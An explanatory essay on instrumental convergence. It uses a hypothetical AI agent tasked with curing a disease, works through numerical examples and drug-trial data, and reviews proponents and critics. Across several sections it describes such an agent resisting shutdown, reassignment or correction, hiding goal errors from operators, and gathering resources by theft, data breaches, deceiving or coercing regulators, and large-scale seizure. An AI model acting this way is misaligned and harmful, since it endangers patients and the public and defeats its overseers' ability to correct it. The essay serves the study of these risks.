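# Instrumental convergence in AI agents asked to cure a disease

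## What is instrumental convergence, and how did curing a disease become an example of it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. AI safety researchers use it to predict how a capable AI system might behave when they know little about its purpose. For example, an AI agent told to cure a disease would do better with more money, laboratories, patient data and influence over the regulators who approve trials, so it has a reason to get them even though nobody asked it to. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the claim its standard form between 2007 and 2012.

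### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. One example is a system that receives an objective, such as finding a drug that halts Parkinson's disease, and then picks the experiments, orders the compounds, reads the results and changes its plan. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes similar systems called "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding system carries it out and updates it as results come in. Software that reads a scan and returns the probability of a tumour is hardly an agent by this definition.

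A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. For the Parkinson's agent, the final goal is a cure, and tissue samples are instrumental because the agent would have no use for them if they stopped helping. The same goal can be final in one case and instrumental in another. A patient values staying alive for its own sake, while the agent working on her disease may value staying in operation only because it can't find a cure once someone switches it off.

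Much of the argument concerns maximisers, which are agents that pick the action with the highest expected value according to their goal. Expected value is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. Suppose the goal counts only whether a cure arrives, and the agent can choose between a research plan with a 30 per cent chance of success and one with a 31 per cent chance. It takes the 31 per cent plan even if that plan costs ten times as much, because the goal does not include cost. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the whole field has worked this way. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calls it the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest.

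Goals can also be open-ended or bounded. An open-ended goal has no point at which more effort or resources stop helping. "Prevent as many malaria deaths as possible" is open-ended, since there is always another death to prevent. A bounded goal has a stated finishing point, threshold or deadline, for instance "by the end of next year, find one compound that clears the parasite from 95 per cent of patients in a trial of 400". "Cure cancer" is mostly vague, though it sounds bounded. It leaves open how many cancers must be cured, in how many patients and with how much certainty, and each of these leaves room for more work.

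### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in conference proceedings the following February, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, used a deliberately harmless example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is turned off, so any action that leads to its being off scores very low by its own goal. Faster algorithms would improve every future game, so it has reason to rewrite its software. It also has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and its goal gives no weight to the harm this does to whoever had them before. *Rational Agents Have Universal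 Drives* (2013) adds money, which would buy chess books and pay for chess tutors. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the survival argument to a single conditional about chess and the off switch. That conditional still holds if the goal is changed from playing chess to "find a cure for Alzheimer's".

Omohundro also argued for treating such systems as maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend money travelling in circles and end up no happier. A research agent with circular preferences like these would pay to move its budget from one vaccine to another until the budget was gone. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Omohundro expected a self-improving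 system to remove its own faults until it fitted that description. Tarsney also models agents as maximisers but is sceptical of such arguments, and Bostrom observed that an agent with no clever bookmaker to exploit it may lose little by being somewhat incoherent. Maximisation is better read as an assumption of the argument for instrumental convergence than as an established result.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. An agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental values would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, across a wide range of goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper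 pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Someone who accepts both theses cannot infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but can still guess some of the things an intelligent machine will try to get.

The lists that the two authors drew up overlap heavily.

| Instrumental goal | Omohundro | Bostrom | For an agent seeking a cure |
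|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Self-protection | Self-preservation | Staying in operation until the last trial reports |
| Keeping one's goals | Protecting the utility function, and the system that measures it, from tampering | Goal-content integrity | Preventing a reassignment from cancer to some other task |
| Self-improvement | Modelling and improving one's own operation | Cognitive enhancement; technological perfection | Better models of the disease, faster laboratory methods |
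| Resources | Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition | Money, computers, laboratories, samples |

Bostrom attached conditions to these instrumental goals. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need to increase its own intelligence. For example, an agent trying to cure cancer has less reason to learn oncology if it can consult good oncologists. New technology has to be useful enough to justify the effort and resources needed to get it and learn to use it. An agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or that competes with others of similar strength, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. The paper's most alarming conclusion, that an extremely wide range of goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, concerns a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that faces no serious opposition.

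The thesis also combines two claims, that certain things would help with most goals and that agents would in fact pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes these claims and holds that the first does not establish the second without further argument.

### From prime numbers to cancer

The oldest of the stories is about mathematics. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the story from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Bostrom's examples are odder: a machine that makes paperclips, one that calculates the decimals of pi, and one that counts the grains of sand on Boracay. These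 examples illustrate that a machine could have reason to gather resources even if its goal is not sinister. They are less persuasive, however, because nobody plans to build a sand-counter, and a listener may well conclude that the remedy is to give machines sensible goals.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) opens with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer. Nate Soares was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His version of the goal is more careful than most retellings suggest. The system must discover a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. Even so, the goal does not rule out stealing resources, multiplying robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects, because the safety clause covers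 only the patient who receives the cure and not the people on whom the system tests failed attempts.

A year later, another MIRI paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, moved the story to Parkinson's disease and made it less sensational. A team asks an advanced machine learning system for plans to find a cure. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that run fast, efficient experiments and do great damage to the biosphere. Both plans acquire resources, whether computers or laboratories, but they differ in how much the agent takes, how it gets it, and the side effects, meaning changes in the world that the goal neither asks for nor forbids. Taylor and her co-authors thought that many of the dangers would shrink if anyone could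 define "without doing anything drastic", and reported that simple attempts usually produce goals that reward something unintended.

The best-known version is Russell's, from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and Thorstad quotes it in full. Someone asks a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer, ideally as quickly as possible, because cancer kills a person every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The request for speed is reasonable, since at that death rate a week's delay would mean about 173,000 more deaths.

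The example is probably compelling partly because curing disease is also a reason given for building such systems. Emilia Javorsky, who trained as a doctor and has worked on AI policy for most of a decade, complains in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that she keeps hearing superintelligence is necessary because it will cure cancer. The thought experiment starts from that promise and explores what a machine might do to fulfill it.

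### The harmful shortcut and the gathering of means

These stories mix two worries. The first is a harmful shortcut, in which the agent reaches its goal in a way that destroys something people care about but the goal left out. The second is that almost any goal, well or badly written, gives an agent reasons to acquire money, equipment and freedom from interference. Taylor and colleagues found both worries in a short 2014 piece by Russell. It lists as one obstacle that an objective may fail to match human values, and as another that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources for its task.

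Either problem can occur without the other. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, someone asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner, and the robot cooks the family cat because there is no meat in the house. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. The robot takes a harmful shortcut without gathering any other resources. By contrast, a chess robot that saves up for a tutor is gathering resources, but it harms nobody.

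Russell has also explained why a shortcut can go to such lengths. Soares quotes the point: when an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the remaining ones to extreme values. The tumour story fits this exactly, and some invented numbers show how. Let N be the number of people in whom the agent induces tumours, and suppose that the time to a cure, in weeks, is

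T = 4 + 1,000,000 / N.

With a thousand subjects (N), the time to a cure (T) is 1,004 weeks, or about 19 years. With a million it is five weeks, and with 100 million it is 4.01. Using all eight billion people alive saves roughly another 100 minutes. A person would have stopped long before that, but an agent whose goal contains only T uses everyone, because doing so still shortens T and the goal gives no weight to N. If the goal also treats each induced tumour as being as bad as one week of delay, the agent minimises T + N, which is smallest at N = 1,000. Adding N to the goal therefore reduces the number of subjects from everyone to a thousand, but inducing cancer in a thousand people is still an atrocity, so the weight given to N matters as well as its inclusion.

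Correcting the goal in this way does not stop the agent from gathering resources. Even if the designers wrote down everything they care about, with the right weights, the agent could still run more trials with more money, so it would still have a reason to raise it, much as an honest research hospital does. The better goal changes how the agent weighs different ways of raising money. Resource gathering is therefore a more general worry than a flawed goal, and it is the worry that instrumental convergence describes.

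Leaving something out of an agent's goal makes its gathering of resources much worse. If the goal omits the biosphere, the agent has no reason to prefer rented computers to a continent of laboratories, if the laboratories are faster. Those resources in turn make larger shortcuts possible. Russell's system could not give every human being tumours within weeks without first acquiring a way to reach them all. His story skips this step, which would take more power than any government has ever had. A mistake in the goal also sets the agent against its operators, who will want to correct it if they notice. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system aware of this has an incentive to hide the mistake, because its current goal is unlikely to be achieved once it is pursuing a different one. The same incentive would do less damage if the goal were correct, because the operators would want to change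 little.

### Who defends the argument and who doubts it

Recent writers tend to group survival, resources and the other instrumental goals under power, the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including when others resist. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, is the most prominent defender of the idea that AI systems will seek power. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a September interview in which Hinton imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide. In his example, a moderately intelligent system would get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that nobody had meant that. But even without that harmful shortcut, he said, a system much smarter than its makers would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) goes further, saying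 that the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

The argument has had sceptics from the start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several early ones, among them Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who saw no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values. The current doubters are mostly philosophers, who question the reasoning more than the forecast. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis on an agent with randomly chosen desires. He accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent, but not that power is one of them. Thorstad doubts that a system able to understand Russell's request would carry it out that way, and finds that none of the leading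 defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe. Tarsney, who takes a middle position, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it may predict little about an agent's behaviour unless the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

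## Why would an agent trying to cure a disease want money, laboratories, patient data and influence over regulators?

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so anyone looking for a cure should expect to test several candidates before finding one that works. Each test costs money, uses laboratories, needs patients and information about them, and has to satisfy a regulator. An agent that wants a cure therefore has reasons to want more money, laboratories and patient data, as well as influence over regulators.

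### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose that each candidate drug works with probability p = 0.05 and costs $100 million to test. These figures are invented, though the real ones are not far off. The chance that one candidate fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n candidates all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them works is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With $1 billion, the agent can run ten tests, which give it a 40 per cent chance of finding a cure. A second billion would pay for 20 tests in total and raise the chance to 64 per cent. A rule change that halved the cost of each test would also allow 20 tests, with no extra money. Better patient data that doubled each test's chance of success, p, to 0.10 would raise the chance of a cure to 65 per cent with the original ten tests. To this agent, the rule change and the data are each worth about a billion dollars.

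If each test has an independent chance p of finding a cure, then before any results are in, adding one more test to a plan of n tests raises the chance of a cure by p(1 − p)^n, since the extra test matters only if the other n all fail. This gain shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

| Budget | Tests | Chance of a cure | Added by one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 40.1% | 3.0 percentage points |
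| $2 billion | 20 | 64.2% | 1.8 |
| $5 billion | 50 | 92.3% | 0.38 |
| $10 billion | 100 | 99.4% | 0.03 |
| $20 billion | 200 | 99.996% | 0.0002 |

With 100 tests in the plan, most people would spend the next $100 million on something else. A maximiser whose goal contains only the cure would still add the 101st test, because the goal gives no weight to anything else the money could buy. The goal in the example has no spending limit, which would cap the number of tests, and no target at which to stop. A plan of 45 tests would meet a target of 90 per cent.

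The formula also assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently, which may not be true. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that researchers have misunderstood the disease and none of the candidates works, while otherwise each works with probability 0.10. A single candidate still has a 5 per cent chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is now 33 per cent with ten candidates and 44 per cent with 20, and it can't exceed 50 per cent however many are tested. Each test still adds something, but an agent in this position would gain more from finding out whether researchers have understood the disease correctly than from another billion dollars.

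### Money

Real drug development has a similar failure rate. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that, from 2014 to 2023, 47 per cent of drug programmes in phase I, which mainly tests safety, went on to the next stage. The success rate was 28 per cent in phase II, where researchers look for early evidence of a benefit, and 55 per cent in phase III, which consists of larger trials. Of the drugs submitted for approval, 92 per cent reached the market. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent, slightly better than the invented 5 per cent.

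Failures also account for much of what a successful drug costs. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, studied 38 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019. The median drug cost $150 million in direct spending. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raised the median to $193 million, and including the cost of abandoned drugs as well raised it to $708 million. The mean was higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

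Other estimates vary widely. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* reports a mean of $173 million per drug, which rises to $516 million including failures and $879 million including both failures and the cost of capital. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the average for 20 large companies at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion the year before. These estimates cover different firms and count different things, so the range is more informative than any single figure. The invented example's implied $2 billion per success ($100 million divided by 0.05) is within that range.

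Large firms also seem to get more testing for their money. Mulcahy and colleagues measured trial activity in patient-months (one patient in a trial for one month). An additional patient-month cost the smallest fifth of firms $11,405 and the largest fifth $6,289. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the firms study. If most of it comes from size, an agent that grew would have more to spend and could buy more testing with each dollar.

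The agent might raise money by working on a different disease. According to Deloitte, obesity drugs now account for about a quarter of forecast sales from the 20 companies' late-stage research. The expected annual return on that research is 7.0 per cent, but only 2.9 per cent without the hormone-based drugs that dominate the obesity market. An agent trying to cure Huntington's disease, which is rare, could reasonably spend its first years developing an obesity drug and put the profits into Huntington's research.

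Few people would object if a company did that, or if the agent applied for grants or asked its operators for a larger budget. Charging desperate patients for a place in a trial would be more questionable. The agent might also trade shares using unpublished trial results, or steal money from other people's accounts. All of these raise n, and an agent whose only goal is the cure has no reason to prefer the honest ones except the risk of getting caught.

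### Laboratories

A larger budget helps only if laboratories and hospitals can run the extra tests. If they can run only 12 tests in total in the example, a second billion dollars raises the chance of a cure from 40 to 46 per cent instead of to 64. A third billion would add nothing unless the agent could use it to create more capacity.

Some evidence suggests that testing is becoming the bottleneck in research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists about how they use AI. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall cautions that the scientists came from online panels,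 so frequent users of AI may be over-represented. The survey covered many fields, but testing is particularly hard in biology. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but somebody has to make a protein and try it in a living system to check a prediction about it.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, picked two candidates, and Google DeepMind's AI agent, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's candidates helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. This is a company's favourable example of its own product, and results in cells may not hold in patients. Still, nobody knew which of the five suggestions were good until they were tested in a laboratory.

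Robots relieve the shortage only partly. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can mostly automate some chemistry experiments, but that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive, and cells grow no faster in them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up some fields much more than others, depending on how well each can remove its validation bottlenecks.

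Trials on people are slower still. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) reports a median clinical development time of ten years in 2025, and lists slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between trials as the main causes of delay. Those gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). At that pace, testing ten candidates one after another would take a century. Testing them all at once would take ten years, but the agent would need the whole billion dollars, all the trial sites and all the patients at the start. An agent in a hurry therefore has reason to gather more resources than one that can wait.

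The agent could rent laboratory time or hire a contractor, as small drug companies do. Booking every suitable laboratory for the next three years might also be legal, but it would hold up other people's research, and a delayed malaria trial has no weight in a goal that mentions only Parkinson's disease. Moving trials to a country with weak protection for volunteers would be worse. The extreme cases, described by Taylor and colleagues and by Soares, are robotic laboratories that wreck the biosphere and the kidnapping of test subjects. The first would relieve a real shortage of laboratories, and the second a real shortage of people to test drugs on.

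### Patient data

Patient data could raise p, because records of who falls ill, how quickly they decline and which of them recover can help an agent choose better candidates. The same records can shorten trials. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes AI systems that search electronic health records for suitable participants, which could reduce the work of recruiting them.

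It is uncertain how much AI has raised p so far. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* discusses an analysis of roughly 60 molecules from companies that specialise in AI. The molecules passed phase I at a rate of 80 to 90 per cent and phase II at about 40 per cent. If phase I success rose to 85 per cent and Norstella's other rates stayed the same, overall success would rise from 6.7 to about 12 per cent, close to the doubling in the example. But the other rates might well fall, because a safe molecule that does nothing for the disease will pass phase I and fail later.

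*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* similarly concludes that AI seems good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not yet removed the doubt about whether acting on a given biological target helps patients. The phase II rate is higher than Norstella's 28 per cent, but the sample is too small to conclude much from the difference. If the paper's conclusion is right, an agent should want data about the disease in people, which is more sensitive, more than it wants data about chemistry.

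Hospitals and health services already hold many such records but must keep them confidential, so an agent would often need permission more than money. Google DeepMind suggests that governments could learn from OpenSAFELY, a British system that gives human researchers secure access to health data. Researchers submit analyses to run on the records and get back only the results. An agent could use such a system without learning who the patients are.

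People with good intentions have sometimes been careless with patient data. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. Two years later the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the trust had not complied with it, partly because patients would not have expected their records to be used this way. The aim of helping patients was also the reason for wanting so many records.

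An agent that cares only about the cure would have the same reason and no separate interest in privacy. It might buy supposedly anonymous data from brokers and identify the people in it, or it might break into a hospital's computers. Data theft is also easier to miss than theft of money, because the hospital still has its copy.

### Influence over regulators

Regulators decide what evidence a drug needs and when doctors may give it to patients. Both decisions affect how many drugs an agent can afford to test, so influence over a regulator can take the place of money. In the example, the rule that halved the cost of a trial helped the search as much as a second billion dollars.

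The FDA recently changed its rules to require one main trial by default instead of two. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) explains why. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad headed its centre for biological products. The single trial still needs support from other evidence, which can include animal studies, results from similar drugs or data from ordinary medical care. An agent with enough patient records might therefore be able to do without a second trial.

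It is less clear how much the change will save. In *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), BioCentury quotes the two officials' claim that the change "will substantially reduce costs for sponsors", but doubts that it will bring the surge in drug development that Makary predicted. Since 1997, the FDA has had legal authority to approve drugs on the basis of a single trial, and it has often done so for cancer drugs. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

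Influence over the speed of review would probably be less useful to the agent. *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 519 drugs in the United States. The median time from a drug's first trial to a decision to pay for it was 9.3 years. In the most recent period, drugs that had at least one expedited route to approval took 9.35 years, and drugs on the standard route took 9.22. The two groups may not be comparable, since regulators mostly reserve the expedited routes for serious diseases. Still, an agent that knew these figures would probably try to change what trials have to show before it tried to get faster review.

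A lower standard of evidence does not make any drug work, however, so its value to the agent depends on the exact goal. Suppose that useful drugs always pass a trial, and that a useless one has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If ten candidates each face two trials, the expected number of useless drugs that get through is

10 × 0.95 × 0.025² ≈ 0.006.

If the agent uses the savings to put 20 candidates through one trial each, the number is

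20 × 0.95 × 0.025 ≈ 0.48.

The chance of a real cure has risen from 40 to 64 per cent, but there is now about one useless approval for every two searches. Supporting evidence of the kind the FDA still requires would reduce the number of useless approvals.

An agent whose goal is a cure would gain if regulators required less evidence that drugs work, because its goal gives no weight to patients who take a drug that does nothing. It would still have some reason to test drugs privately, so that it does not mistake an ineffective drug that did well by chance for a cure. An agent whose goal is to get a drug approved lacks that reason and would do best under a regulator that approved everything.

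There are several ways to influence a regulator, and they differ mainly in what happens to the regulator's own judgement.

| Method | Example | What happens to the regulator's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting better evidence | Running a larger trial and handing over all the data | The regulator has better grounds for its decision |
| Lobbying | Asking legislators to require one trial; funding a campaign by patients | The rules or priorities change, but the regulator can still reach its own view of the drug |
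| Misleading | Leaving deaths out of a safety report | The regulator decides on false information |
| Coercing | Threatening to publish a reviewer's medical records | The reviewer decides out of fear |

Better evidence is usually the most expensive way to influence a regulator. Leaving a few deaths out of a report costs almost nothing if nobody finds out, so an agent with no commitment to honesty would choose between doing that and running a larger trial by comparing only their costs and risks. The boundary between lobbying and deception is not always clear. An agent might help real patients write to the FDA, which is ordinary lobbying, or write ten thousand letters itself and sign them with invented names, which is deception.

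Staff shortages at the FDA could make some of these methods easier. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency has more than 1,000 vacancies and is still recovering from a mass departure of staff last year. Overstretched reviewers may have to rely more on what applicants tell them, which would make a clear application more helpful and a misleading one more dangerous. An agent could also offer the FDA free software for reading applications. The software might be useful, but it would also shape how reviewers read the agent's own application.

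An agent could also use rivalry between countries to influence regulators. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, describes Operation Trialblazer, a US government plan, and asks whether it is enough to help American trials catch up with China's. An agent could offer its trials to whichever government asked for the least evidence, without lying to or threatening anyone.

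### How patients and companies have sought the same influence

The best-known human precedent is the campaign by AIDS activists in the United States. In October 1988 ACT UP, a group formed in New York the year before, held a protest of more than a thousand people outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Some activists also taught themselves how trials work, argued with researchers about study design and later sat on research committees.

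The FDA loosened its rules over the next few years. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a change in blood counts, while research continues. The activists had combined evidence, lobbying and disruption, and blocking a doorway falls somewhere between lobbying and coercion.

Some AIDS activists later pushed for slower drug approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush the approval of a new drug, saquinavir, and to ask for a large trial instead. Many people with AIDS were taking drugs without knowing whether they would live any longer, and they might never find out if the FDA approved drugs on weak evidence.

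Rare-disease groups are seeking similar influence today. FDA's *Lessons Learned from our Roundtable with Rare Disease Advocates* (2026) describes a meeting between the agency's leaders and 15 advocates. In a July opinion piece about a treatment for Huntington's disease, *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*, Cover (2026) accused the agency of going back on a promise of faster cures. By October the agency had a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs, as Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*. The order of events helps to explain why groups keep applying pressure, though it does not prove that the pressure worked.

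Drug companies have more regular ways to influence regulators. Since 1992 they have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's drug reviews, and every five years they negotiate with the agency over how quickly those reviews should be done. Some companies have also lied to regulators. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, a maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million.

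These groups wanted influence over a regulator because it helped them get what they already wanted, whether that was treatment or sales. This supports the claim that an AI agent looking for a cure would have a reason to want it too. The precedents are weaker evidence of how far the agent would go. The AIDS activists were often patients themselves, with a personal stake in whether the drugs worked, and they cared about many things besides a cure. Companies have rivals who watch them, employees who may report them and executives who can go to prison. An agent with a single goal might have none of these restraints, and it could run many copies of itself to deal with every reviewer individually.

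In other respects an AI agent would be weaker than a patient group such as ACT UP. It has no vote and no illness, and it can't protest in person. Legislators who listen to a dying patient may have no reason to listen to a program, so the agent would probably need human allies or have to hide that it is an AI. Its operators can also switch it off.

### Staying in operation and keeping the goal

Money and laboratories are no use to an agent that stops running before the results arrive, and in medicine the results can take a decade. Suppose the agent in the example runs one test a year for ten years, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators switch it off for good before the result comes in. Its chance of finding a cure falls from 40 to about 25 per cent. The risk of shutdown reduces that chance roughly as much as cutting $450 million from its budget would.

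This calculation assumes that nobody carries on the work. Omohundro's chess robot cannot play while it is off, but a cure is just as good if somebody else finds it. An agent that wants the disease cured therefore loses nothing if an equally capable successor takes over its data and budget. It has a reason to avoid shutdown only if shutdown would end or slow the search. This may often happen, since operators who switch off an agent because they distrust its methods are unlikely to give its successor the same freedom.

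Reassigning the agent to another disease would set back its current goal as much as switching it off would. Smaller corrections would also set that goal back. For example, if the operators noticed that the agent had booked every laboratory, they might add a penalty for delaying other people's research, and the agent would then run fewer tests.

Soares describes a system that learns its goal from examples that people have labelled as good or bad. It might predict that further examples will lower its rating of the outcomes it currently ranks highest. If it can modify itself and simply takes whichever action it rates best, it might remove the part of its code that learns from the examples. A lock on that code would be unreliable once the system understood its own workings, so Soares would prefer a design in which the system gives removing that code a low rating from the start. In medicine, the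 examples might be an ethics committee's decisions about which trials are acceptable. An agent that wanted as many trials as possible could predict that every refusal would leave it with fewer.

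## What do the formal proofs show, and do they show that the agent would act?

The case for gathering resources has so far rested on one task and some invented numbers. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that agents with almost any goal do best by gathering resources or staying in operation. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much we can conclude from it about what an agent would do.

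### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares published one of the earliest of these proofs. Their model divides the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and decides how to share its resources among them. Resources are anything that makes further actions possible, including energy, matter and technology. The agent's goal assigns a score to each region's final state, and the agent follows the plan with the highest total score.

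An agent is indifferent to a region if it scores every state of that region the same. An agent looking for a cure may be indifferent to a stretch of farmland and still have a use for it, for example as a site for solar panels to run its computers. The panels take energy to build but later return more than they took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns more resources than it uses a "cheap lunch".

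The main theorem compares the best score the agent can achieve without any resources from the region with the score of a plan that needs extra resources, which a cheap lunch in the region could supply. If the plan with extra resources scores higher, every optimal plan draws resources from the region. This follows because the region itself adds the same amount to the total score whatever happens to it, so a plan that leaves it alone can't make up for scoring worse elsewhere.

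In the drug-testing example, the agent's score is the chance of a cure, which is 0.40 with its own billion dollars and 0.64 with a second billion. If a region the agent is indifferent to can supply the second billion, and the gain in score outweighs the effort of getting it, every optimal plan draws resources from that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the theorem to an agent that cares about the region up to some limit. Let Δu be the difference in score between the region's best and worst states. The conclusion still holds if

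score with the extra resources > score without them + Δu.

If Δu = 0.1, the agent would give up at most ten percentage points of its chance of a cure to move the region from its worst state to its best. The right-hand side is then 0.50, which is less than 0.64, so every optimal plan still draws resources from the region. If Δu = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.70, which is more than 0.64, so the theorem doesn't establish whether optimal plans draw resources from the region.

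The agent might take the region's resources even then. Suppose the region starts in its best state, and taking the resources would lower the region's score by only 0.05. The agent would gain 0.24 and lose 0.05, so it would take them. If taking them would lower the score by the full 0.3, it would not. The theorem allows for the worst possible damage, so it gives an answer only when the agent's gain would outweigh even that.

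Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit. It assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do and maximises a score summed over separate regions. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, which makes its survival awkward to represent.

No real system plans this well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to answer a related worry, that nobody can predict a very intelligent machine. Someone playing against a much stronger program can't predict its next move but can predict who will win. Similarly, if the best plan uses the farmland, a system that comes close to maximising will probably use it too, provided it can work out how.

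### Trade and seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define "seizing" resources as taking actions that increase the agent's pool of resources, so earning a wage would count. For example, an agent might use its spare computers to read scans for a hospital and spend the fees on trials. It would be drawing resources from the hospital's region in the theorem's sense, but the hospital would be better off. The theorem therefore does not show that anyone gets hurt.

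Like Waser, J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave well to gain from trade. The model predicts trade, but only as long as trade brings the agent more than force or other means would. Nothing in the theorem makes the agent prefer buying resources to stealing them when stealing would use up less of what it already has.

Suppose a group of hospitals would sell access to its patient records for $300 million. Breaking into its computers would cost $5 million, and if the hospitals found out, the agent would lose its whole $1 billion budget. If r is the chance of discovery, the expected cost of theft in millions of dollars is

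5 + 1,000r.

This is less than 300 when r is below 0.295. An agent that cares only about the cost buys the records if it expects the hospitals to catch it more than about 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise steals them. Better security or needing the same hospitals' help next year makes buying more attractive, while greater skill at breaking into computers makes theft more attractive.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may well be the easiest way for the agent to get resources from people, as long as it is not much more powerful than humanity. They expect this to change if the agent gains what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Nobody could then stop it from covering the land with robotic laboratories.

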